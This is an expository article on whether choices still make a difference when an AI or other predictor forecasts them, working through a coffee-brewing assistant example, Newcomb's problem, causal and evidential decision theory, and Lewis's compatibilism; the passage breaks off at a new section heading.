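# AI prediction of human choices and whether predicted choices still make a difference

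## What it means for a predicted choice to make a difference

A machine that forecasts a person's choice can act on the forecast before the person chooses, so the thing they are choosing about may already be in place when they make up their mind. This raises the question of whether the outcome still depends on the choice. Philosophers took up the question before engineers did. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory (the study of how one ought to choose), a predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty depending on its forecast of what a person will take. Writers on free will ask what would have been different if a person had acted otherwise, supposing that everything the person does follows from the past. The same question now arises in laboratories, where a computer can react to a movement before the person makes it, and with AI models that stand in for particular people.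 The most extreme case is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that arranges the world around what people are going to choose.

This section is about whether outcomes still depend on a person's choice when a machine has predicted it. An example set in a kitchen illustrates the question. Some people may also find being predicted unpleasant or insulting, but that is a separate matter.

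### An assistant that brews ahead

Suppose a household's AI assistant makes the hot drinks. Each morning it predicts whether one person will want coffee or tea, and it brews that drink before the person comes down. The person then decides and asks for one or the other.

A diagram can show the parts of this story joined by arrows. The person's *decision rule* is at the top. This is their settled way of choosing in this situation, such as coffee on most days but tea after a bad night. One arrow runs from the rule to the *choice*, which is what the person asks for. Another runs from the rule to the *forecast*, because the assistant has learned most of the rule from watching months of breakfasts. The forecast leads to the *advance action*, here the brewing. The advance action and the choice each have an arrow to the *outcome*, the drink that the assistant serves.

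No arrow joins the choice and the forecast directly. The forecast came first, so the choice did not cause it, and the person never hears the forecast, so it does not affect the choice. The two usually agree because both come from the same decision rule. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) draw essentially this diagram for Newcomb's problem in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, which is also the source of the term "decision rule" as used here.

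How much a person's choice affects the outcome depends on what the assistant does when its prediction is wrong. An action taken in advance is *final* if it stands whatever the person then chooses, as when the assistant has made one pot of coffee and serves it even if the person chooses tea. The action is *revisable* if the assistant changes it when the choice differs from the prediction, for example by pouring the coffee away and making tea. The same action can be revisable in one respect and final in another, since the assistant can replace the coffee with tea but can't recover the time the kettle takes.

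### Comparing two mornings

A choice makes a difference to an outcome if the outcome would have been different had the choice been different. Philosophers call this relation *counterfactual dependence*. Suppose a person asks for coffee and gets it. The choice made a difference to the drink if asking for tea would have brought tea, but not if coffee would have come anyway. Where luck plays a part, the choice made a difference if coffee would have been much less likely had the person asked for tea. David Lewis built a theory of causation on counterfactual dependence, and wrote that the difference a cause makes must be "a difference from what would have happened without it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001).

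Dependence is narrower than causation, as a stock example shows. Two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills the dictator. The second sees this and holds fire, but would have shot if the first had not. The first assassin caused the death, but the dictator would have died without that shot. Similarly, if a person makes their own coffee while an assistant stands ready to make it if they don't, they cause the coffee to exist, but whether there is coffee does not depend on them. Here, asking whether a choice mattered means asking whether the outcome depended on it.

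There are two ways to imagine the other Tuesday, when the person asks for tea. One is to keep the morning exactly as it was up to the moment of asking and change only the word the person says. The pot then still holds coffee, and if the brew is final, they get coffee. The other is to reason backwards. If this person had asked for tea, they would probably have been in the mood for tea, the assistant would probably have predicted it, and the pot would hold tea. Philosophers call this *backtracking*, and Lewis excluded it from questions of causal dependence. On Lewis's reading, the past stays as it was until just before the act, even if the comparison then requires supposing a small "miracle", a local break in the laws of nature.

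Woodward's barometer example in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* shows why one would exclude backtracking. Low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings on a storm. Backtracking from the reading to its cause makes "if the reading were low, there would be a storm" true, since a low reading would mean low pressure. But pushing the needle down by hand would not bring on a storm, because the reading does not cause the weather.

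People seem to reason as Lewis describes when the story is plainly causal. Woodward describes an experiment in which people learned that one billiard ball sets a second moving, which sets a third moving. Asked what would have happened if the second ball had been unable to move, almost all held the past fixed, judging that the first ball would still have moved and the third would not. This gives limited support to the idea that the first way of imagining Tuesday is the usual one, because the balls form a simple chain and nothing in the experiment's setup predicted what the second ball would do and acted on that prediction.

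### A thousand breakfasts

Suppose the brew can't be changed once it's made, and someone keeps a log for 1,000 mornings. The person chooses coffee on 700 of them and tea on 300, and the forecast is right 95% of the time in both cases. On the coffee mornings, the assistant brews coffee 665 times and tea 35 times. On the tea mornings, it brews tea 285 times and coffee 15 times. Coffee therefore arrives on 95% of the mornings when the person chooses coffee and 5% of the mornings when they choose tea. Someone who saw this gap of 90 percentage points in the log might well conclude that the person controls what gets brewed.

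That gap is a correlation, like the one between the barometer and the storm. Testing whether the choice itself affects the outcome requires an *intervention*, which sets one variable in a causal model from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes and leaving everything upstream unchanged. In the diagram, an intervention on the choice erases the arrow from the rule to the choice. Woodward adds that whatever sets the variable must not affect the outcome except through that variable, because otherwise the test can't show whether the variable itself has an effect.

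In the kitchen it could go like this. After the brewing, a visitor tosses a coin, writes "coffee" or "tea" on a card accordingly, and hands it to the person at the foot of the stairs. The person asks for whatever the card names. Upstream nothing has changed. The assistant has forecast from the rule as it always does, and over 1,000 mornings it has brewed coffee on 665 + 15 = 680 of them. The coin has no connection with any of this, so coffee arrives on 68% of the mornings when the card names coffee, and on 68% of the mornings when it names tea. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation marks an intervention with the word "do":

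P(coffee served | choice = coffee) = 0.95 and P(coffee served | choice = tea) = 0.05

P(coffee served | do(choice = coffee)) = P(coffee served | do(choice = tea)) = 0.68

The choice has no effect on the drink. The coin has to be tossed after the brewing because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, a randomised trial of this sort works only if the predictor could not have foreseen the assignments. If the coin had been tossed earlier, in view of the assistant, the assistant could have brewed to match the card. The old correlation would then have returned, because the coin would have affected the brewing without acting through the choice.

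Next, suppose we set the rule instead of the choice, by making the person a coffee drinker or a tea drinker early enough for the change to show in whatever the assistant bases its forecast on. For the arithmetic, only the drink the rule yields that morning matters. Both arrows out of the rule are intact, so the forecast changes along with the choice. The person gets coffee 95% of the time with a coffee rule and 5% of the time with a tea rule. The rule's effect is therefore 90 percentage points, all of it through the forecast and the brewing and none through what the person says downstairs.

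Whether this 90 matches the 90 in the log depends on where the mistakes come from. According to *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, an essay on causal models of choice, a predictor can go wrong because it has imperfect access to whatever lies behind the choice, or because whatever lies behind the choice fails to settle it. The kitchen figures assume the first. The person always follows the rule, and the assistant misreads it one time in twenty. If instead the assistant read the rule perfectly and the person now and then departed from it on the stairs, the log could look the same. Setting the rule would then shift the drink by 100 points, while setting the choice would still shift it by zero.

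If the brew can be revised, the person gets coffee whenever they ask for coffee and tea whenever they ask for tea, with or without the coin. The forecast affects only how long they wait.

| What the comparison varies | Coffee arrives, coffee side | Coffee arrives, tea side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final brew: sort the log by what the person chose | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
| Final brew: set the choice, leave the rule alone | 68% | 68% | 0 points |
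| Final brew: set the rule | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
| Revisable brew: set the choice, leave the rule alone | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The zero in the second row is the choice's effect on the drink. Even when the brew is final, the choice affects other outcomes, such as whether the person gets the drink they asked for. That happens on 68% of mornings when the card names coffee, but on only 32% when it names tea. So the question "does the choice make a difference?" is incomplete unless it specifies an outcome.

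### Prediction and determinism

If a forecaster predicts a person's choices correctly 95% of the time, it may seem that the person never had a choice. The underlying worry is *determinism*, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. People have long used prediction to explain determinism. In 1820 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body, and could therefore predict the whole future.

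The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* says that, for any finite predictor inside the world, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". A deterministic world can contain systems so sensitive to tiny disturbances that no one in it could forecast them, and a world with real chance can have parts that are easy to forecast. The kitchen assistant's predictions depend only on a person having habits, so its record is no evidence either way about whether the laws of physics are deterministic.

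Choices would still make a difference if determinism were true. A choice can have sufficient causes in the past and still be one of the causes of what comes next. If someone raises a hand because they chose to, then, other things being equal, the hand would have stayed down without the choice. Many people's first reaction is that determinism would make choices irrelevant, because earlier causes would already have settled the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) reports that philosophers on both sides of the free will debate widely agree that this is a mistake.

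Fatalism is the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does, so choices make no difference to them. Suppose an assistant predicts that a person will choose coffee and brews a pot in advance. If the assistant won't change the pot, the person will get coffee whatever they ask for. Their choice then makes no difference to what they drink, and no special laws of nature are needed to explain why. If the assistant would instead make a different drink on request, what the person drinks would depend on their choice, even if determinism were true.

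*Compatibilism* here means the view that a person can be able to act otherwise even if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) uses the word more broadly, to include philosophers who think that free will does not require an ability to act otherwise. Whether compatibilists are right is a different question from whether a choice makes a difference. For example, a person who will be served coffee whatever they ask for may be able to ask for tea, on any theory of ability, but asking for it would not change what they get.

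### Which comparison answers the question

With a final brew, the log gives 90 points, the coin gives zero, and the changed rule gives 90. MacDermott and colleagues show that the leading theories of rational choice differ over whether a person weighing an option should treat it as evidence (as in the log), as an intervention on the act (as with the coin), or as an intervention on the rule. The log fails as a measure of what a choice does for the same reason as the barometer, but it is harder to decide between the other two.

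The argument for the coin is that the pot is already full, and nothing the person says at the foot of the stairs changes what is in it. Woodward suggests that people also treat their own voluntary actions as interventions by default, and that the habit serves them well. Someone who flips an unfamiliar wall switch and sees a light go on and off is usually right about what the switch does. But the habit can mislead. In a badly run drug trial, a doctor may choose who gets the drug without noticing that the choice is influenced by how healthy each patient looks. The doctor's decisions are voluntary, but they are still correlated with a separate cause of recovery. Asking for coffee from an assistant that has already forecast the request is similar. The person gets what they ask for on 950 of the 1,000 mornings, and it will feel as if asking caused it.

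Some philosophers go further and hold that a choice must itself be independent of other factors, as a coin flip is. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that the dispute over Newcomb-like problems depends on whether one reasons from the act or from an intervention that brings it about. Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, finds the independence requirement appealing because it fits the common-sense thought that a genuine choice is up to the chooser and not influenced by the other factors in play. Stern also grants that one could reasonably think this asks too much of a choice.

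*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* gives reasons for thinking so. If the rule fully settles what the person will say, no outside factor could make the choice depart from the rule, but the choice is still real. Robots face decisions in this position, and perhaps people do too. Where there is an outside factor, it may be something like a random electrical fluctuation in the muscles, which the person can't control. The card at the foot of the stairs has a similar defect, since on those mornings the person isn't deciding what to drink.

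This is a good argument against equating real choices with interventions, but it doesn't change the fact that the person's word had zero effect on whether coffee came. For Woodward, a causal claim is about what would happen under an intervention, even if nobody could carry one out, and coffee would have come whichever word the person had said.

The case for the rule is that people ask for tea because of how they choose, not because of a twitch or a coin toss, and if they chose differently the assistant would most likely have brewed differently. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the founding paper of the theory that favours this comparison, describes the change as one in a logical fact, how a person's decision function behaves, whereas the older causal theory changes a physical fact, how the person's body behaves. A forum post, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, argues that neither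 knowing in advance what someone will do nor doing it for them ends that person's agency by itself, as long as they keep their own influence over what the action is. An assistant that brews whatever the person's rule yields seems to preserve that influence on most mornings.

This account is weakest on timing. A person who resolves today to become a tea drinker may find tea in the pot next week through ordinary cause and effect, because the new rule comes before the new forecasts. But a resolution made on the stairs comes too late to change this morning's pot, which the assistant made from the rule as it stood at dawn. Over many mornings, then, the rule plainly makes a difference. On a single morning, the comparison is with what would have happened if the person had been someone who chooses differently, and whether that tells them anything about the choice in front of them is open to dispute.

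"Did my choice matter?" can therefore mean "would the drink have been different if I had said something else, with everything up to then the same?" or "would it have been different if my way of choosing had been different?" If the brew can be revised, the answer to both questions is yes. If it is final, the answer is no to the first and nearly always yes to the second. Which question a person has in mind matters little when only a breakfast drink is at stake, but when the stake is a million dollars, people who agree about every figure in the table will still disagree about what to ask for.

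## Newcomb's two boxes: a machine that fills a box before the choice

Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the morning brew example, but with a million dollars at stake. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

A person is offered two boxes, an open one that holds $1,000 and a closed one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the closed box (which philosophers call *one-boxing*) or both boxes (*two-boxing*). Earlier, a predictor with an outstanding record forecast what this person would do. It put the million in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The person knows all of this except what the forecast was.

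Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 magazine column, consists mostly of Nozick's own comments. Nozick suggests picturing the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains to test a theory of human psychology. He also closes the loophole of leaving the choice to chance by having the predictor put nothing in the closed box if it expects the person to do that.

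The kitchen diagram also fits this story, with filling the box in place of brewing. Once the predictor fills the box, it never goes back to change the contents.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Two ways to do the sums

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. Someone can then work out the average payoff given each choice:

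One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. If it is right with probability *p*, one-boxing averages $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing averages $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5005, so one-boxing leads at any accuracy above 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss. (This counts every extra dollar as worth the same as the last.)

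The other calculation treats the contents of the closed box as already fixed. Let *q* be the probability that the box contains the million. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, because it pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. Nozick imagines that the closed box has a transparent back and that someone has been looking into it for a week. If this onlooker wanted the person choosing to get rich, they would hope that person took both boxes, whether or not the million was there.

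*Evidential decision theory* generalises the calculation that favours one-boxing. On this view, a person should choose the act that would be the best news if they learned they had done it, weighting each payoff by its probability given the act. *Causal decision theory* generalises the calculation that favours two-boxing. On this view, a person should instead choose the act with the best expected effects, weighting each payoff by how probable it would be if they did the act and holding fixed whatever the act can't affect.

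People have always disagreed about which choice is right. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner's magazine with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Most of the others called the set-up impossible or inconsistent, and five proposed cheating. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

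### What the choice settles and what it indicates

If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxing looks better by $979,000. The closed box is full for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers, and that difference of 98 percentage points in the chance of $1 million is worth $980,000. One-boxers give up the $1,000 in the open box, which leaves $979,000. The choice itself determines only whether the person gets that $1,000, since the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and the $980,000 reflects how much the choice indicates about which of these the predictor did.

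An intervention separates the two, as the card at the foot of the stairs did in the kitchen. Suppose 1,000 people play, of whom 500 are disposed to take one box and 500 to take both. The predictor fills the closed box for 495 of the one-boxers and, by mistake, for 5 of the two-boxers, so 500 boxes are full. After the filling, someone tosses a coin for each player to decide whether they must take one box or both. Those who take one box average $500,000, and those who take both average $501,000. The million doesn't depend on the choice, because both options include the closed box and its contents are already fixed.

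Nozick distrusts the $990,000 calculation because of a hypothetical case about an inherited disease. A person knows that one of two men is their father. One died young of the disease, and his children inherit a scholarly temperament along with it. The other had neither. The person would somewhat prefer to be an academic than a professional baseball player, but reasons that an academic career would be a sign of the gene, and so picks baseball to escape an early death. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The father's identity is already settled, and a choice of career won't change it. Nozick doesn't think the case settles Newcomb's problem, though. Whatever makes Newcomb's problem less clear might also be a reason to choose differently in it, so anyone who offers such a parallel has to explain that difference in clarity.

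One difference could be that the would-be academic already feels drawn to scholarship, so they have the bad news before they choose and the career adds nothing to it. Some evidential decision theorists treat Newcomb's problem the same way. They argue that once a person has noticed their leaning towards one box or two, the choice gives no further evidence about the forecast, so even an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls this the "tickle defense". Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, points out that the defense fails if the forecast also reflects whether the person will follow through on the leaning. The choice is then still evidence about the forecast, and evidential and causal decision theory give different advice.

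The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, which doesn't make them rational. The economist William Bamberger was one of the few two-boxers among Gardner's correspondents to say where one-boxers had gone wrong. He thought they compared the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take both, when the question is what a single person would get from each option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel argued for taking both boxes even when the predictor is perfect, because a person who takes one box and gets the million would still have done better by taking both. This claim about what the person would have won relies on Lewis's way of imagining the alternative.

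A causal decision theorist can accept that it is worth becoming a one-boxer before the predictor makes its forecast, since that changes the rule the forecast is based on, and still hold that one-boxing afterwards forfeits $1,000. Some of Gardner's correspondents hoped to get both benefits. If the forecast came after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try to settle on one box and then perhaps change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarks that they underestimated the predictor, which would detect just such a tendency to switch.

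Newcomb's problem doesn't require backward causation, because the shared decision rule already explains the predictor's success. A few readers wondered, though, whether the choice might cause the earlier forecast. Newcomb thought this idea ran into difficulty if the predictor writes down a whole number and the player wins the million only if the number is prime, since a choice surely can't make a number prime. Nozick answers that a believer in backward causation need only say that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote.

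### Whether a choice is an intervention

In 1994 Glymour and Meek proposed that the two theories' apparent disagreement about what it is rational to do is really a disagreement about a fact. On their proposal, everyone should use the evidential formula and pick the option with the highest expected payoff given that option. One-boxers and two-boxers differ only in whether they calculate the payoff given the act itself or given an intervention that brings the act about, with two-boxers using the intervention. *Decision and Intervention*, by Stern, quotes a passage from the 1994 paper that locates the disagreement in "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making".

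The proposal depends on a rule called the Causal Markov Condition, which connects causal diagrams to probabilities. It requires two variables in a diagram to be statistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or they both cause a third variable whose value is already known. In Newcomb's diagram, an intervention is a new arrow into the choice from outside. Neither the intervention nor the forecast causes the other, and they have no common cause, so under the rule an intervention to take one box gives no information about what is in the closed box. The evidential formula now gives the figures from the coin-toss experiment, $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both.

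Stern finds the proposal attractive because it would remove an embarrassment for causal decision theorists, who otherwise have to recommend an option that they expect to leave the person worse off. But a player who thinks of their choice as an intervention has to think that the predictor can't foresee it. The predictor has foreseen nearly everyone else's choice, and the player has no reason to believe they are the exception.

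According to Stern, a two-boxer could answer that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, which must be independent of the other factors in the story. On this view, the player should be confident that they are not making a genuine choice, but should choose as they would if they were. The answer is consistent, but the advice is odd because it applies to a situation that the player thinks they are almost certainly not in, and doesn't cover the one they think they are in.

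### Choosing when the outcome is known

*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock, 2015) extends the proposal to "exotic" situations involving crystal balls or time travellers. In these situations, the person has reliable news about what will happen after the choice, so the forecast is about an outcome rather than the choice itself.

In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern explains Hitchcock's method with an invented case. Suppose smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an infallible oracle tells someone who would enjoy smoking that their lungs will blacken. On Hitchcock's method they should smoke, even though smoking causes cancer in this world, because once they take it as known that their lungs will blacken, an intervention to smoke is no further evidence of cancer. The blackened lungs correspond to a box that the predictor has already filled.

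The person has to suppose first that they intervene, and then add the oracle's news. If they added the news while supposing no intervention, they would learn only that their lungs will blacken if they make no choice, and smoking might still matter.

### Stern's two objections

Stern has two objections to using interventions in this way. The first is that the Causal Markov Condition applies to objective chances, while a person deciding what to do has to rely on their own degrees of belief. Events can be correlated according to those beliefs even when they are not correlated according to the chances.

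In Stern's example, someone in New Orleans is sure that rain there and bad air in Shanghai on the same day are causally unconnected. Two meteorologists both treat the events as independent, but a pessimist puts the chance of each at 80% and an optimist puts it at 40%. One of them is right, and the person has no idea which, so they should be 60% confident of bad air in Shanghai. Then it rains in New Orleans. Rain was twice as likely if the pessimist is right, so the person should now be two-thirds confident in the pessimist. Their confidence in bad air should rise to 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 40%, or about 67%. The rain in New Orleans is evidence about the air in Shanghai, though neither influences the other.

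The same thing can happen with a choice. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* gives a numerical example that also applies to the boxes. Suppose a player thinks that the chance they will intervene to take one box and the chance that the closed box is full are equally likely to be both 90% or both 10%. On either hypothesis, the intervention and the contents of the box are independent. But if the player intervenes to take one box, they should become 90% confident that both chances are 90%. The probability that the box is full is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they intervene to take both boxes, it is 0.18. The expected payoffs are $820,000 for one box and $181,000 for both, so one-boxing again has the higher expected payoff, even though the player has treated both options as interventions.

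The second objection concerns foreknowledge, and so applies to Hitchcock's extension. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be born underweight. Underweight babies do better on average if the mother smoked, because smoking is then the likely explanation for the low weight, and the main alternative is a more dangerous genetic condition. The woman would find smoking slightly unpleasant, and it can't change the baby's genes. But smoking and the genetic condition both cause low birth weight, and the Causal Markov Condition allows two unconnected causes to be correlated only when an effect they share is already known, as it is here. In the same way, someone who has food poisoning and learns that lunch was fine should become more suspicious of dinner. An intervention to smoke is therefore good news about the baby's genes, and someone who follows the formula could smoke to get that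 news.

Stern's earlier paper uses Nevin Climenhaga's simpler example of the same mistake. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door. A resident sees in a crystal ball that their front door will be down in the morning. If they kick it down themselves, the probability that the burglar has picked their house falls back to about 1 in 1,000. The formula can therefore favour kicking the door down, even though this has no effect on which house the burglar picks.

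### Limits on the chances of a choice

Stern tries to rescue Glymour and Meek's proposal by adding conditions on what counts as a genuine choice. Under *Chance Transparency*, a choice is genuine only if the person is certain of their chance of taking each option. A stronger condition, *Chance Indifference*, requires that every option have the same chance.

Either condition handles the meteorologists case. Choosing one box was evidence about the closed box because that choice was more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose instead that the chance of intervening to take one box is 50% under both. Then the player's choice gives them no evidence about which hypothesis is true. The probability that the closed box is full stays at 50%, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in expectation.

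The birthweight case needs the stronger condition, because even if the pregnant woman were certain of all the chances, the oracle's news would still connect her smoking with the baby's genes. Under Chance Indifference, the news that the baby will be underweight raises the chance that she will smoke above 50%, so her choice is no longer genuine. To keep the choice genuine, Stern suggests she suppose that something outside the diagram will make the baby underweight, whatever she does and whatever its genes. Smoking is then no evidence about the genes, and she has no reason to start.

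Stern doesn't insist that Chance Indifference is true and admits it may be naive, since upbringing, genes and personality dispose people to choose in particular ways. The condition fits Newcomb's problem especially badly. The predictor succeeds because people have settled ways of choosing, and for someone who would almost certainly take one box, the chances of the two options are far from equal. Under this condition, the people whose choices are easiest to predict never make a genuine choice, and neither does the coffee drinker in the kitchen, who picks coffee on 70% of mornings. Stern says that if such conditions are too demanding, that could be the start of a new argument against two-boxing. The argument would count only against defences of two-boxing that require choices to be interventions.

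### A decision with no outside cause

Schwarz defends two-boxing without that assumption. Suppose the player is like the coffee drinker who always follows the rule, in that their brain state fully determines their choice, and the predictor errs only by misreading that state. Glymour and Meek's formula requires the probability of a full box given an intervention, but there are no interventions in this player's world. The player still has to decide, and their thinking about the money is part of how their brain state produces the choice.

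A defender of interventions could reply that we need only imagine an intervention, without believing that it ever happens, as with Pearl's "do". But as Stern observes, the result is then no longer an ordinary conditional probability, and the theory looks much more like the older versions of causal decision theory. The two sides would then disagree about which formula to use, and not only about a fact.

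Schwarz recommends going back to one of those older versions, which David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed around 1980. The person lists the possible ways things might be that their choice can't affect. In Newcomb's problem there are two that matter, a full box and an empty one. They work out what each option would bring in each case, and then average, using how confident they are in each case before they choose:

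One box: *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $0

Both boxes: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead. The calculation doesn't need an intervention, and it works just as well for someone whose choice is fully caused by earlier events. It also avoids the problem with the meteorologists, because the person doesn't adjust *q* based on what they are about to do.

The million doesn't depend on the choice, because the predictor has already finished with the box. This is true wherever the choice comes from, even if it has earlier causes. But causal and evidential decision theorists still disagree about what it is rational to do, and the calculation won't persuade someone who thinks that *q* should change with the option under consideration.

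### Two different games

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the two sides do not really conflict, because they have different games in mind. Benford worked with Newcomb, who said he would take just the closed box and asked why anyone would fight a God-like being.

Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer "Fearful" and the two-boxer "Realist". Both consider the probabilities of the four combinations of forecast and choice, but they disagree about which probabilities the predictor and the player control. In Fearful's game, the predictor controls how accurate the forecast is for each choice, and the player controls only how likely they are to take one box or both, so one-boxing is best. In Realist's game, the predictor controls how likely it is to forecast each option, and the player can set any probabilities for their choice, independently of the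 forecast, so two-boxing is best.

Wolpert and Benford prove that if the predictor is right more than 50% of the time for both choices, the player's choice can be independent of the forecast only if the player always does the same thing. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time for both choices, and the player takes each option half the time. The player then takes one box 99% of the time when the forecast is one-boxing and 1% of the time when it is two-boxing, so the choice isn't independent of the forecast. Conversely, if the player could take both boxes three-quarters of the time whatever the forecast, a perfect predictor would be impossible. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's exact accuracy, a focus of much of the debate, is irrelevant, and that Newcomb's question is not properly posed until someone specifies whether the game fixes the predictor's accuracy or lets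 the player choose independently of the forecast.

The proof correctly shows that it is inconsistent to claim both that the predictor is reliable and that people's choices are statistically unrelated to its forecasts. But two-boxers can accept the correlation and deny only that the choice produces it, as causal decision theorists do. Wolpert and Benford's models contain only two variables, the forecast and the choice, so they can't represent the most natural account of how the predictor works, in which a decision rule leads to both and neither causes the other.

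Their analysis also leaves out time. They point out that their mathematics would not change if the "prediction" came after the choice, and they say this clarifies the two positions. Fearful would then worry that the predictor can see the choice, and Realist would assume that the choice can be hidden. But the order matters a great deal to whether the million depends on the choice. If the predictor watched the player choose and then filled the box, taking one box would cause the million to be there, and a causal decision theorist would take one box. In Newcomb's story the predictor fills the box first, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

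Wolpert and Benford don't say which game a real person facing the boxes would be in, and probability theory alone can't settle it. The answer depends on whether, at the moment of choosing, only the movement of the person's hand towards one box or two could have been different, or whether the brain state that the predictor had already measured could have been different too.

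## Lewis's raised hand: if the predicted person had chosen otherwise

In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), David Lewis examined what would have to be different for someone to act otherwise. In his example, he has just put his hand down on his desk. Suppose determinism is true, so that the state of the world long ago and the laws of nature together settled that he would do this. Lewis held that he was still able to raise his hand instead.

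The consequence argument, which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen made famous, is an objection to this view. If determinism is true, everything a person does follows from the distant past and the laws of nature. Nobody can make the laws or truths about the past false. So nobody can make anything that follows from them false, including the fact that Lewis's hand would go down.

### Two claims about the laws

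If Lewis had raised his hand, the distant past and the laws couldn't both have been as they were. Lewis held on to the past and accepted that an actual law would have been broken. This may sound like a claim to supernatural powers, so he separated a weak thesis from a strong one:

- *Weak thesis:* A person can have the ability to act in a certain way even though a law would have been broken had they acted that way.
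- *Strong thesis:* A person can have the ability to break a law, either because their act would itself be a law-breaking event or because it would cause one.

Lewis accepted the weak thesis and rejected the strong one. Someone who threw a stone faster than light would break a law, because their throw would cause an event that the laws rule out. If their hand also moved faster than light, the throw would itself be such an event. But Lewis thought that if he had raised his hand, some other event would already have broken a law, and raising his hand would neither have been that event nor have caused it.

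This gives Lewis a reply to the consequence argument, which has the premise that nobody can make the laws false. If the premise means only that the strong thesis is false, Lewis accepts it, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means that the weak thesis is false too, the conclusion follows, but Lewis sees no reason to accept the premise. *Local Miracle Compatibilism* (Beebee 2003) takes its title from the philosopher John Martin Fischer's name for accepting the weak thesis and rejecting the strong one.

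### Where the miracle falls

A miracle in Lewis's sense is an event in an imagined world that breaks the laws of the actual world. It doesn't break the imagined world's own laws, because a world's laws hold for everything that happens in it. In the imagined world where Lewis raises his hand, the miracle might be a few extra neurons firing in his head a moment beforehand. From then on everything follows the actual laws, and his hand goes up.

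The reason for putting the miracle there comes from Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*. On his theory, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the A-worlds most similar to ours. For ordinary conversations, he ranked what counts towards similarity:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the actual laws.
2. Make the region of space and time in which the facts match exactly as large as possible.
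3. Avoid even small, local violations.
4. Give little or no weight to facts that match only approximately.

In *Of Miracles and Interventions*, Glynn compares two possible worlds in which Lewis raises his hand at noon. Under determinism, a world that never violates our laws of nature must differ from ours at every moment back to the beginning, so no part of its history matches ours exactly. A world with one small miracle just before noon matches ours exactly until then. This second world is more similar to ours because a large region of exact match outranks avoiding a small violation of law.

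According to Lewis, a third world that returned to the actual course of events after the hand went up, so that the future matched as well, would need more than another small miracle. A raised hand reflects light, moves air and leaves memories in anyone who saw it, and removing all these traces would take violations of the laws of nature in many places at once. Events typically leave many traces, each enough, given the laws, to show that the event happened, but they rarely have many separate causes that were each enough to produce them. It is therefore easy to break away from the actual course of history but very hard to rejoin it. Lewis uses this asymmetry to explain why the future depends on what people do now and the past doesn't.

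Lewis's explanation of why the past is fixed may be wrong. Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that it fails in many ordinary cases because of how thermodynamically irreversible processes behave. Glynn responds by stipulating that the relevant worlds are those with a small miracle just before the event. This abandons Lewis's explanation but keeps his answers about what would have happened.

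The miracle can't always come at the last instant. In Beebee's example, someone stays at their desk, and we ask what would have happened if they had reached the pub in ten minutes' time. They could vanish a tenth of a second before the deadline and reappear in the pub doorway, but this would take an enormous miracle. It would take a smaller miracle for them to suddenly want a beer after five minutes and walk there in the usual way. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett calls this run-up a "ramp", and for a raised hand it is very short.

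The miracle comes before the raised hand and leads to it, so the movement doesn't cause the miracle. Lewis adds that the movement can't be the miracle either. He didn't actually raise his hand, so the movement couldn't begin until events had already diverged from their actual course.

### Adding a machine that forecasts the vote

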